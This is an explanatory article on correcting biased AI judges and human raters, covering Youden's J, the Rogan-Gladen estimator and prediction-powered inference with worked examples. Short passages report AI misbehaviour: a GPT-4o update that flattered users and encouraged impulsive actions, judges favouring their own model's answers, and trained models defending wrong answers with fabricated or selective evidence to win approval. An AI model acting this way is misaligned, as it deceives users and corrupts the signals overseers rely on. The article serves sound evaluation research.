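# Extracting reliable signal from biased AI judges and human raters

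## How a biased judge can still carry information

Most of what an AI system writes has no answer key, so someone or something has to read it to check whether a summary is faithful or medical advice is sound. Developers use two kinds of graders. A *judge* is a language model that grades an AI system's outputs, following written instructions about what counts as good. A *rater* is a person who grades them, usually as one of a pool. Some pools consist of paid annotators or specialists, and others of the general public. For example, *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects people's questions to language models and their preferences among the answers.

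The verdicts go into benchmark scores, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks a system handles acceptably, and into comparisons between systems, such as two versions a developer might release. They also go into training. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. Errors in the ratings can therefore affect how the model usually responds.

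Careful human review of every output would avoid many of these errors, but it costs too much. Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* gives the expense and time of human review as the reasons to use a judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical question answering, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) put 620 questions from clinicians to eight models, producing 4,960 answers. The study needed 13,760 judgements, each a ranking of eight answers or eight conversations. Physicians could not routinely do that much work, but an AI judge can do it for very little money. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, the best configuration tested reached 71% agreement at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation. *Judge Reliability Harness*, by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), reports that judges can approach human levels of agreement on open-ended text but remain sensitive to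 the wording of the prompt and prone to several known biases.

### Bias and noise

Suppose a thermometer always reads three degrees high, so it shows 23 when the temperature is 20. This error is *bias*, which has a consistent direction and does not shrink when readings are averaged. Another thermometer is right on average, but individual readings are off by a degree or two in either direction. Its error is *noise*, which averaging reduces because it has no consistent direction. For anyone who knows about the three degrees, the biased thermometer is still the better instrument, because subtracting three corrects every reading. A thermometer stuck at 20 can't be corrected, even though it is sometimes exactly right, because its reading does not change with the temperature.

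AI judges show both noise and bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Noise was a small problem. Nine of the judges met a standard criterion of consistency with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. However, on three of four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the best judge's error was larger than the typical gap between the raters. Repeating the scoring with the same judge mostly made its scores more precise without correcting this error.

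A pool of raters has the same weakness when its members make the same mistakes. Averaging their ratings removes independent mistakes, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that some mistakes are shared, because raters who work under the same strain may shift their standards in the same direction. They would then agree with each other, so a quality check that looks for disagreement would not catch the shared error. The paper identifies a risk to audit for but does not establish how common it is.

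### Measuring a judge against reference labels

Measuring a judge's bias requires some items that also have a more trustworthy verdict. A *reference label* is the verdict treated as correct when checking a judge or rater, and it usually comes from careful human review. The *calibration set* is the set of items that have both a reference label and the judge's verdict. Reference labels are also imperfect. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the correlation between the two trained raters' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

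With pass-or-fail verdicts, a calibration set fits into a table of four counts. In this invented example it holds 200 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, by reference label | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Bad, by reference label | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The judge's *raw score*, its average verdict without correction, is 132 out of 200, or 66%. The true pass rate is 60%. Two further numbers describe how the judge errs:

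- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes: 108 out of 120, or 0.9.
- *Specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge fails: 56 out of 80, or 0.7.

*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which here gives 0.6. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that decides by coin toss has a J of 0. A judge that passes everything also has a J of 0, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, and its raw score is 100% whatever it grades.

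*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference a judge measures between two systems equals the true difference multiplied by J, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. If a new version of a system raises the true pass rate from 60% to 70%, the judge in the table reports a rise from 66% to 72%. The direction is right, but the measured improvement is six percentage points instead of ten.

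The same judge can score one system too high and another too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge with these two error rates. Its raw score is too high for any system with a true pass rate below 75% and too low for any system above that. A system that is right 90% of the time would score 84%.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, can be a poor guide to which judge to use. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The stricter judge caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while the more lenient judge caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The lenient judge is more accurate, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses were acceptable. But the strict judge has the higher J, the share of violations caught minus the share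 of acceptable responses wrongly flagged, at 0.61 to 0.49. A judge that never flagged anything would reach 92% accuracy on these responses with a J of zero. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, picking by a rescaled version of J found the best judge for ranking five models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for picking by accuracy.

A biased judge's verdicts carry information if they vary with the true quality of what is being judged. A known, constant offset is then harmless, because an analyst can subtract it. If a judge is often right for reasons unrelated to quality, its verdicts contain no information about quality to recover.

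Error rates measured under one set of instructions may not hold steady under another, even when the judge and the answers stay the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had judges check the same response against one rule alone and against a larger set of rules that included it. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply encouraging a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice. It found no violations when it checked the reply against the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the long public document on model behaviour that contains this rule. Such inconsistencies were almost always towards leniency, and they grew with the size of the ruleset in every model tested.

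### Five kinds of bias

A constant offset takes less information to remove than any other bias, because a single number corrects it. Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points in their average scores for the same Brazilian essays, from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. Correlation with the human scores did not reveal these differences, since it ignores constant offsets, and all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

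An offset of this kind cancels when a developer compares two systems, because both scores contain it, but it can make many pass/fail decisions wrong. With the pass mark at 600 points, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human reference. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-scored essays cut that to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. Much of the judges' error was not an offset.

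Correcting compressed or stretched scores takes a second number, for the scale. A judge that compresses its scores marks weak work too high and strong work too low, relative to its own average. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which covers six traits of writing such as grammar and cohesion, 36% of the reference labels were at level 4 or 5. In one group of five judges, no judge put more than 9.3% of its scores for any trait at those levels. Individual human raters put 25% of their scores there, which is also below the labels but much closer to them.

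Noisy human scores can make a fair judge look as if it compresses the scale. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that a rater marked too low by accident, and a fair judge will score those higher. Sunkavalli guarded against this by grouping essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. On two of the four English sets, all eleven judges were still harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, made up of long narratives, the typical judge stretched the scale instead. Rescaling can correct either distortion as long as the judge still scores better essays higher, but it can't recover a difference between essays that the judge scored the same.

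Some biases depend on a feature of the answer, and people have them as much as models do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants on advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated replies that affirmed the user's actions about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not. In one of the experiments, the consensus of other people was that the user was in the wrong. The compar:IA project likewise warns that confident, conversational or emoji-filled answers may win votes over more cautious ones of similar substance.

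Soumik found that formatting had the largest effect on judges, which mostly favoured text with headings and lists over plain prose. Some judges preferred longer answers, while another preferred shorter ones. Older findings may also not apply to a new judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no preference for length in 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from it. Removing such a bias requires measuring the feature and separating undeserved credit from deserved credit, because a longer answer sometimes scores higher for being more complete.

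A bias that differs between the systems under comparison is even harder to handle, because it does not cancel when their scores are compared. Suppose two systems each answer 70% of questions well, but the judge in the table fails 70% of the first system's bad answers and only 50% of the second's. Their raw scores are then 72% and 78%, so the second system appears to lead by six points although the two are equally good. A common cause is a judge's preference for its own model's answers. All eight judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

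Researchers disagree about how much of this is true favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the effect in earlier measurements to judges' uncertainty about the questions. After an adjustment for judge quality, self-preference almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems but persisted on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only slight favouritism towards stories from a judge's own model family. Whatever the cause, if a judge's error rates differ between systems, correcting the scores requires separate reference labels for each system.

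A bias is hardest to handle when the graded system can exploit it. The system's outputs then change in response to the judge's errors, and the link between verdict and truth can weaken after someone has measured it. OpenAI encountered this with human raters in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good before release.

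The same process can make approval a worse guide to correctness. Earlier studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that training greatly amplified human raters' slight preference for longer answers. In one case, models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or selective evidence, which raised human approval while correctness barely changed. A calibration set collected before such training contains few of the answers that now cause the errors.

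### Correcting, reversing and discarding

A developer with a biased source can correct its verdicts, reverse them or discard them. To correct them, the developer needs verdicts that vary with the truth, an estimate of the bias, and some reason to believe the estimate applies to the outputs being judged. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the estimate can be the source's sensitivity and specificity, which the Rogan-Gladen estimator (1978) uses to recover the true pass rate from the observed one. For other biases, the developer must estimate an offset and a scale, the effect of a particular feature, or separate error rates for each system.

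*Reversal* means taking the opposite of a source's verdict as the signal. It makes sense only if the source is usually wrong (has a negative J) and stays that way on new data. A small calibration set can show a negative J by chance for a judge that is slightly better than a coin toss, and reversing that judge would make it slightly worse than chance.

*Discarding* is right when J is close to zero. With a J of 0.05, a true difference of ten points between two systems shows up as half a point, and scaling it back up multiplies the sampling error by twenty. Discarding is also right when the bias changes faster than anyone can collect new reference labels, which may happen when a system is training against the judge. To justify discarding a source, a developer needs enough reference labels to rule out a useful J, positive or negative. Without any reference labels, a developer cannot tell which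 of the three responses is right for a source, and a high raw score does not help.

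## Correcting an average score from the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists dealt with biased raw scores long before anyone used a language model as a judge. A screening test misses some people who have a disease and flags some who don't, so the share who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed this in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and gave a formula for adjusting the estimate. The formula works equally well for a judge, with good outputs in place of ill people and passes in place of positive tests.

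### Deriving the formula

A judge's passes come from two groups of outputs. Among the good outputs, it passes a share equal to its sensitivity. Among the bad ones, it passes a share equal to one minus its specificity. If θ is the true pass rate and p is the raw score, then on average

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Multiplying out the second term and collecting everything that contains θ gives

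p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

The first bracket is Youden's J, so the raw score equals J times the true rate, plus a constant. Subtracting the constant and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

The judge in the earlier table has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6 and p = 0.6θ + 0.3. Its raw scores translate as follows:

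| Raw score | True pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 |

The raw score is correct only when the true score is 0.75, because the two kinds of error then cancel. The judge wrongly fails 10% of the good outputs, which is 7.5% of all outputs, and wrongly passes 30% of the bad ones, which is also 7.5% of all outputs.

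This judge's raw score should never fall below 0.30 or rise above 0.90, whatever it grades. If it does, the formula gives an estimated true rate below zero or above one. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, note that analysts usually replace such a result with zero or one. This can hide a problem. An impossible result may be due to chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the error rates are wrong for the outputs being graded.

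*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue, and corrected the judge's rates separately for each catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

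The correction uses three estimates: the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each adds its own sampling error. If Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, n is the number of outputs the judge scored, and the calibration set contains m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

The first term is the sampling error of the raw score, which shrinks as the judge grades more outputs. The second is the uncertainty about specificity, weighted by the square of the share of bad outputs, because specificity affects only those. The third is the uncertainty about sensitivity, weighted by the square of the share of good outputs for the same reason. The formula treats the calibration set and the scored outputs as independent samples.

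Suppose the judge in the example scores 1,000 new outputs and passes 66% of them, and its error rates come from the earlier calibration set of 120 good and 80 bad answers. The three terms are then 0.00022, 0.00042 and 0.00027. Adding them, dividing by J² (0.36) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.05. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%.

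If the judge graded a million outputs instead, that interval would narrow only to about 51% to 69%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that more verdicts reduce the first term but cannot remove the uncertainty from the human labels.

The second term can dominate when good outputs, or cases of a disease, are rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In separate validation data, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

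About four fifths of that variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people with one false positive among them. With no false positives, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative. A developer's corrected estimate of a rare failure can be unstable in the same way if only a few dozen calibration items are free of that failure.

### Why a small J magnifies every error

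Dividing by J undoes the judge's compression of the scale, but it also enlarges any error in the raw score by the same factor. A raw score from 600 outputs has a standard error of about 0.02. Dividing by a J of 0.6 raises that to about 0.03, while dividing by a J of 0.1 raises it to 0.2. With an error that large, a system with a true pass rate of 50% could easily appear to have a rate of 30% or 70%.

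The standard error grows as 1/J, so the variance and the number of labels needed to compensate both grow as 1/J². For example, suppose one judge is right on 80% of both good and bad outputs (J of 0.6) and another is right on 55% of each (J of 0.1). If half the outputs are good and each judge has graded a very large number of them, the second judge needs about 56 times as many calibration labels for the same precision. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

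*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the effect on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges graded the answers of one small model, Gemma 3 12B. Their J values were 0.40 and 0.64 in mathematics, but 0.09 and 0.18 in biology. The 95% interval for the lowest value, 0.09, ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so even its sign was uncertain. The corrected intervals for the model's accuracy in biology covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J alongside any corrected score, with a confidence interval for each.

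### Confidence intervals and the number of labels

The variance formula can understate the uncertainty when the calibration set is small. If a judge happens to pass all ten good outputs in the set, its estimated sensitivity is 1 and the third term is zero, as if the sensitivity were known exactly. To avoid this problem, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the counts for each error rate before computing the variance, and they adjust the raw score similarly. They also shift the centre of the confidence interval slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1.

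The interval comes from work on disease prevalence by Lang and Reiczigel (2014). Flor and colleagues compared it with older methods on about a million simulated data sets. The older methods' 95% intervals contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time, and most of these methods treated sensitivity and specificity as known. The Lang-Reiczigel interval performed as intended, as did a Bayesian method that gave slightly shorter intervals.

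Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 scored outputs and 200 calibration items. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate they tried. An interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

Lee and colleagues also estimate that, for this judge, with a raw score of 0.30 and unlimited verdicts, a developer needs about 200 labelled calibration items, half good and half bad, to get an interval shorter than 0.1. That figure is optimistic, because the code printed in their paper gives an interval of length 0.13 for 200 items and reaches 0.10 only at about 360. The example is also favourable, because a raw score of 0.30 corresponds to a true rate of zero for this judge, and the cut-off at zero removes the lower half of the interval. At a raw score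 of 0.60, by the same calculation, a developer would need about 650 items.

With smaller calibration sets, corrected scores are too imprecise to be very informative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores of two experimental conditions using 48 calibration items for each. The interval for the difference between them ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, and the paper concludes that 48 items per condition are too few for a precise corrected result.

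A developer can get more from a fixed number of labels by dividing them unequally between good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten items of each kind, which gives rough error rates. They then choose the two numbers so that

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) ]

The first factor gives more labels to whichever kind of output seems more common, and the second gives more to the kind on which the judge makes more mistakes. For the judge in the example and a budget of 200 labels, the rule assigns about 168 labels to good outputs and 32 to bad ones when the raw score is 0.90, and about 40 to good and 160 to bad when it is 0.30. Lee and colleagues derive the rule for judges with sensitivity and specificity close to 1, but in their simulations it also shortened the intervals for weaker judges.

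The rule can be difficult to apply because nobody knows whether an output is good until someone has labelled it. It is easiest to apply when a developer already has labelled outputs or can write deliberately flawed ones. Looking for bad outputs only among those the judge has failed would leave out the bad outputs it passes and make its specificity look perfect.

Scales with more than two grades need even more labels. The correction uses a table of how often the judge gives each grade to outputs that truly deserve each grade, so six grades require 30 error rates instead of two. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers graded from "strong reject" to "strong accept" by a judge that favoured the middle grades, with 200 calibration items. The judge graded 157 papers "accept" when the true number was 200, and the correction raised the count to 195. But the correction barely reduced the error for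 "weak reject", which had a true count of 300. The raw count was 22 too high and the corrected count was 20 too low. They suggest merging rare grades with neighbouring ones before correcting.

### The Chatbot Arena test

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues used its votes to test the correction on six models from 2023. They treated the human votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 trials, they estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the pairs and corrected its scores on the other 90%.

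The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality, such as Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5, whose true win rates were 36% and 30%.

The width of the intervals matters for rankings. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges and counted how often each put all six models in the right order:

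| Judge | Pairs used for calibration | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the first two judges, whose biases had put models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so the correction mostly added noise and made its ranking much worse. With four times as many calibration pairs, the corrected ranking was better than the raw one, partly because the raw ranking got worse with fewer pairs left to average. A correction that removes bias from every score can still lead to worse decisions when it is estimated from few labels.

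### When human labels alone are better

A developer who pays for calibration labels could instead have people grade a random sample of the outputs in question and report the average grade. In the running example, 200 such labels would give an interval of about 7 points either side of the true 60%. Using the 200 labels to calibrate the judge would give about 9 points either side, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The judge doesn't help here because labels provide less information about the system when they are used to measure the judge's error rates.

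Lee and colleagues work out when the judge does help. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, and the judge can grade as many outputs as needed, the corrected score has the lower variance when the true rate lies within

½ ± √( ½ − 1/(4J²) )

If J is below about 0.71, the quantity under the root is negative, so no true rate qualifies. A J of 0.71 corresponds to a judge that is right about 85% of the time on both good and bad outputs. A judge that is right 90% of the time beats human labels for true rates between 17% and 83%, and one that is right 95% of the time beats them between 6% and 94%. Near 0% or 100%, human labels alone are precise because almost all of them agree. The judge in the running example does not beat human labels at any true rate.

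Some real judges meet this threshold and others don't. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, and none improved on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini did qualify for estimating GPT-4's win rate. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty and expect better judges to qualify more often. That improvement may be limited on Chatbot Arena, where the reference labels are votes by individual users. If two users would often vote differently on the same pair of answers, no judge can match the votes closely enough to reach a high J.

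The comparison covers a single evaluation in which people could have graded the outputs themselves. When they can't, a judge below the threshold can still be worth keeping. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* recommends the correction when direct ratings of the target outputs are unavailable or too expensive and the calibration data are representative and plentiful. One set of labels can also serve many evaluations, as long as the judge's error rates don't change. When people can label some of the outputs under evaluation, a developer can combine those labels with the judge's scores. Fiedler cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) as showing that a refined form of prediction-powered inference, which does this, is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

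### When the raw score is better

The raw score is sometimes closer to the truth than the corrected one. Fiedler's *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* describes a result by Greiner (2003), who showed by approximation and simulation that the corrected estimate can have the larger mean squared error. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The correction reduces the bias but increases the variance, so it lowers the error only when it reduces the squared bias by more than it increases the variance.

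Both outcomes are possible with the same judge. Suppose the judge in the running example scores 1,000 outputs, and a calibration set of 200 has the same share of good outputs:

- If the true rate is 30%, the raw score averages 48%. Its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 18 points, and the corrected score's is about 6.
- If the true rate is 70%, the raw score averages 72%. Its typical error is about 2.5 points, and the corrected score's is about 5.

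A developer doesn't know the true rate, but can tell roughly whether the correction helped from its size. If the correction moves the score by much less than the corrected score's standard error, it probably hasn't brought the estimate any closer to the truth. The corrected interval is still worth reporting, because an interval around the raw score ignores the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

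Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected score has less bias than the raw one once the calibration set is large enough, but the corrected score can still be too noisy to be useful. For a judge that is right 55% of the time on both good and bad outputs, the corrected score has less bias when there are more than about 110 labels. With 110 labels, however, its standard error would be at least 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

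Another correction avoids dividing by J. In the earlier calibration table, 82% of the answers that the judge passed were good, and so were 18% of those it failed. Applying these two shares to new passes and fails gives an estimate with less variance. But both shares depend on the percentage of good answers in the calibration set, which was 60%. If the true rate rises to 70%, the raw score rises to 72%. This method then gives an estimate of 64%, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives 70%. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) compares the mean squared errors of the two methods and finds that neither is always better. The Rogan-Gladen estimator has the lower error when the true rate has moved far enough since calibration, and how far depends on the sample size, the true rate and the accuracy of the classifier.

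### The assumption of equal error rates

The Rogan-Gladen estimator requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the set being scored, though the share of good outputs can differ. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.7 on the calibration set but only 0.6 on the new outputs, perhaps because the mistakes in them are harder to spot. With a true rate of 60%, the raw score is 70%, and the formula corrects it to 67%. The remaining error is the change in specificity, multiplied by the share of bad outputs and divided by J. For a judge with a J of 0.1, the same change would produce an error of 40 points. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not reduce this error, and the confidence interval would not reflect it.

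Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the estimator in epidemiology. AI evaluation has the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, then corrected the resulting rates. The study measured the judge's sensitivity (0.87) and specificity (0.97) on 164 pairs of items and applied these figures to 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared items from two human reviews, but none of the 164 did. The paper describes the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

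When a judge's error rates depend on a feature such as length, a developer can estimate separate rates for short and long answers and correct each group's score before averaging. Each group then needs enough good and bad calibration items of its own.

The way people collect reference labels can also distort the error rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the human labels towards it. This bias makes the judge's sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are, so the formula corrects too little. Hiding the verdict until the person has chosen a label avoids this.

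## Correcting an average score with human labels on the same outputs

When people can grade some of the outputs under evaluation, a developer can correct the judge's average score without knowing its sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's average score over all the outputs and subtracts the judge's average error, measured on a small random sample that people have also graded.

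Suppose an AI judge grades 20,000 outputs and passes 60% of them, and people grade a random 200 of them. On those 200, the judge passes 58% and people pass 48%, so the judge's pass rate is ten points too high. Subtracting ten points from 60% gives an estimate of 50% for the pass rate if people had graded all 20,000.

Rearranging the sum shows what the judge contributes:

estimate = human average on the sample + (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

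estimate = 0.48 + (0.60 − 0.58) = 0.50

The judge's average score was two points higher on the full set than on the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly weaker outputs. PPI therefore adds two points to the human average.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. In a random sample, the judge's average is the same as in the full set, apart from sampling error, so the term in brackets is zero on average. The quality of the judge affects only the variance, which is

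(variance of the judge's verdicts) / N + (variance of the judge's errors) / n

where N is the number of outputs the judge graded, n is the number people graded, and an error is the judge's verdict minus the human one. The first term is tiny when N is large. The second is small if the judge's errors are nearly the same on every output. A judge whose scores are always exactly ten points too high has errors with no variance, so a single label would be enough to correct it.

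A judge that picks its labels by coin toss makes the estimate less precise. If half the outputs are good, the judge's errors have twice the variance of the human labels, so PPI with 200 human labels is only as precise as 100 human labels with no judge.

Whether the corrected average is unbiased depends on how the developer chooses the outputs that people grade. If people grade only the outputs that users complained about, the judge's average error on that sample may differ from its average error overall. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, though recent extensions let the choice of the next label depend on earlier results. Developers can also label some kinds of output more often than others, as long as they weight each label by the inverse of that output's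 chance of being selected.

### Giving the judge a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ (lambda), so that a poor judge would do less damage:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the human average alone. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.49.

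The best λ is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. It is slightly lower if the judge has not graded many more outputs than people have. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the ratio is the share of the judge's passes that are good minus the share of its fails that are good. Suppose the 200 labels in the example divide like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
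|---|---|---|---|
| Good, by reference label | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Bad, by reference label | 36 | 68 | 104 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

People approved 69% of the outputs that the judge passed and 19% of those it failed, so the best λ is the difference, 0.5. If the verdicts were unrelated to quality, the two shares would be equal and λ would be zero. With a weak judge, λ is near zero, so the method relies almost entirely on the human labels.

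With few human labels, PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone, because the developer has to estimate λ from those same labels and errors in λ add variance. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the PPI++ abstract's claim of confidence intervals that "always improve" on those from human labels alone holds only when there are many labels. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200.

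Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate also makes the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested this on AlphaFold, a model of protein structure whose predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true values. With 20 labels, the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the interval from human labels alone.

The recommended method is to split the labels into two halves, choose λ on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the bias that comes from reusing labels, but raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or about 0.35 with 20 labels. If the judge is useless, the variance with 20 labels is only 11% higher than without the judge.

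### The efficient estimator and the Rogan-Gladen formula

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* works out the most precise estimate that a developer can get from a large set of verdicts and a small random sample of labels. The method that achieves it, the *efficient estimator*, has three steps:

1. For each verdict the judge can give, find the average human grade of the sampled outputs that received it.
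2. Assign that average to every output with the same verdict, and take the mean over all outputs.
3. Add the average remaining error on the labelled sample. For pass-or-fail verdicts this is zero.

In the example, 60% of all outputs are passes, each counted as 0.69, and 40% are fails, each counted as 0.19. The estimate is 0.49, the same as PPI++ gives with the best weight.

This correction also appeared in the discussion of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It avoids dividing by J but gives a wrong estimate when the share of good outputs has changed since calibration. That problem does not arise here because the labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored.

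The three methods differ in how they predict a human grade from a verdict. PPI uses the verdict unchanged, PPI++ multiplies it by λ, and the efficient estimator uses the labels to learn the average human grade for each verdict. With only two possible verdicts, multiplying by the best λ is as good as learning both averages, so PPI++ and the efficient estimator are equally precise in large samples.

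The estimators can differ on a longer scale. The paper simulated a judge that gave scores of 1, 2 or 3, where outputs scored 3 could have a true average anywhere from 3 to 9. The efficient estimator gave the narrowest intervals when the true average rose much more between scores 2 and 3 than between 1 and 2, because no single multiplier fitted both increases.

If the calibration labels are a random sample of the outputs being scored, the Rogan-Gladen estimator is equivalent to PPI++ with λ set to 1/J. The judge in the example has a J of 0.49, so λ is 2.05 and the estimate is 0.48 + 2.05 × 0.02 = 0.52.

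| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 48% | ± 7 points |
| PPI++ | 0.5 | 49% | ± 6 points |
| PPI | 1 | 50% | ± 7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.05 | 52% | ± 12 points |

This explains why PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen. The variance grows as λ moves away from its best value, which is between 0 and 1 for any judge with a positive J. PPI uses a λ of 1 and Rogan-Gladen uses 1/J, which is at least 1, so PPI's λ is at least as close to the best value. The paper proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, in which case they are equally precise.

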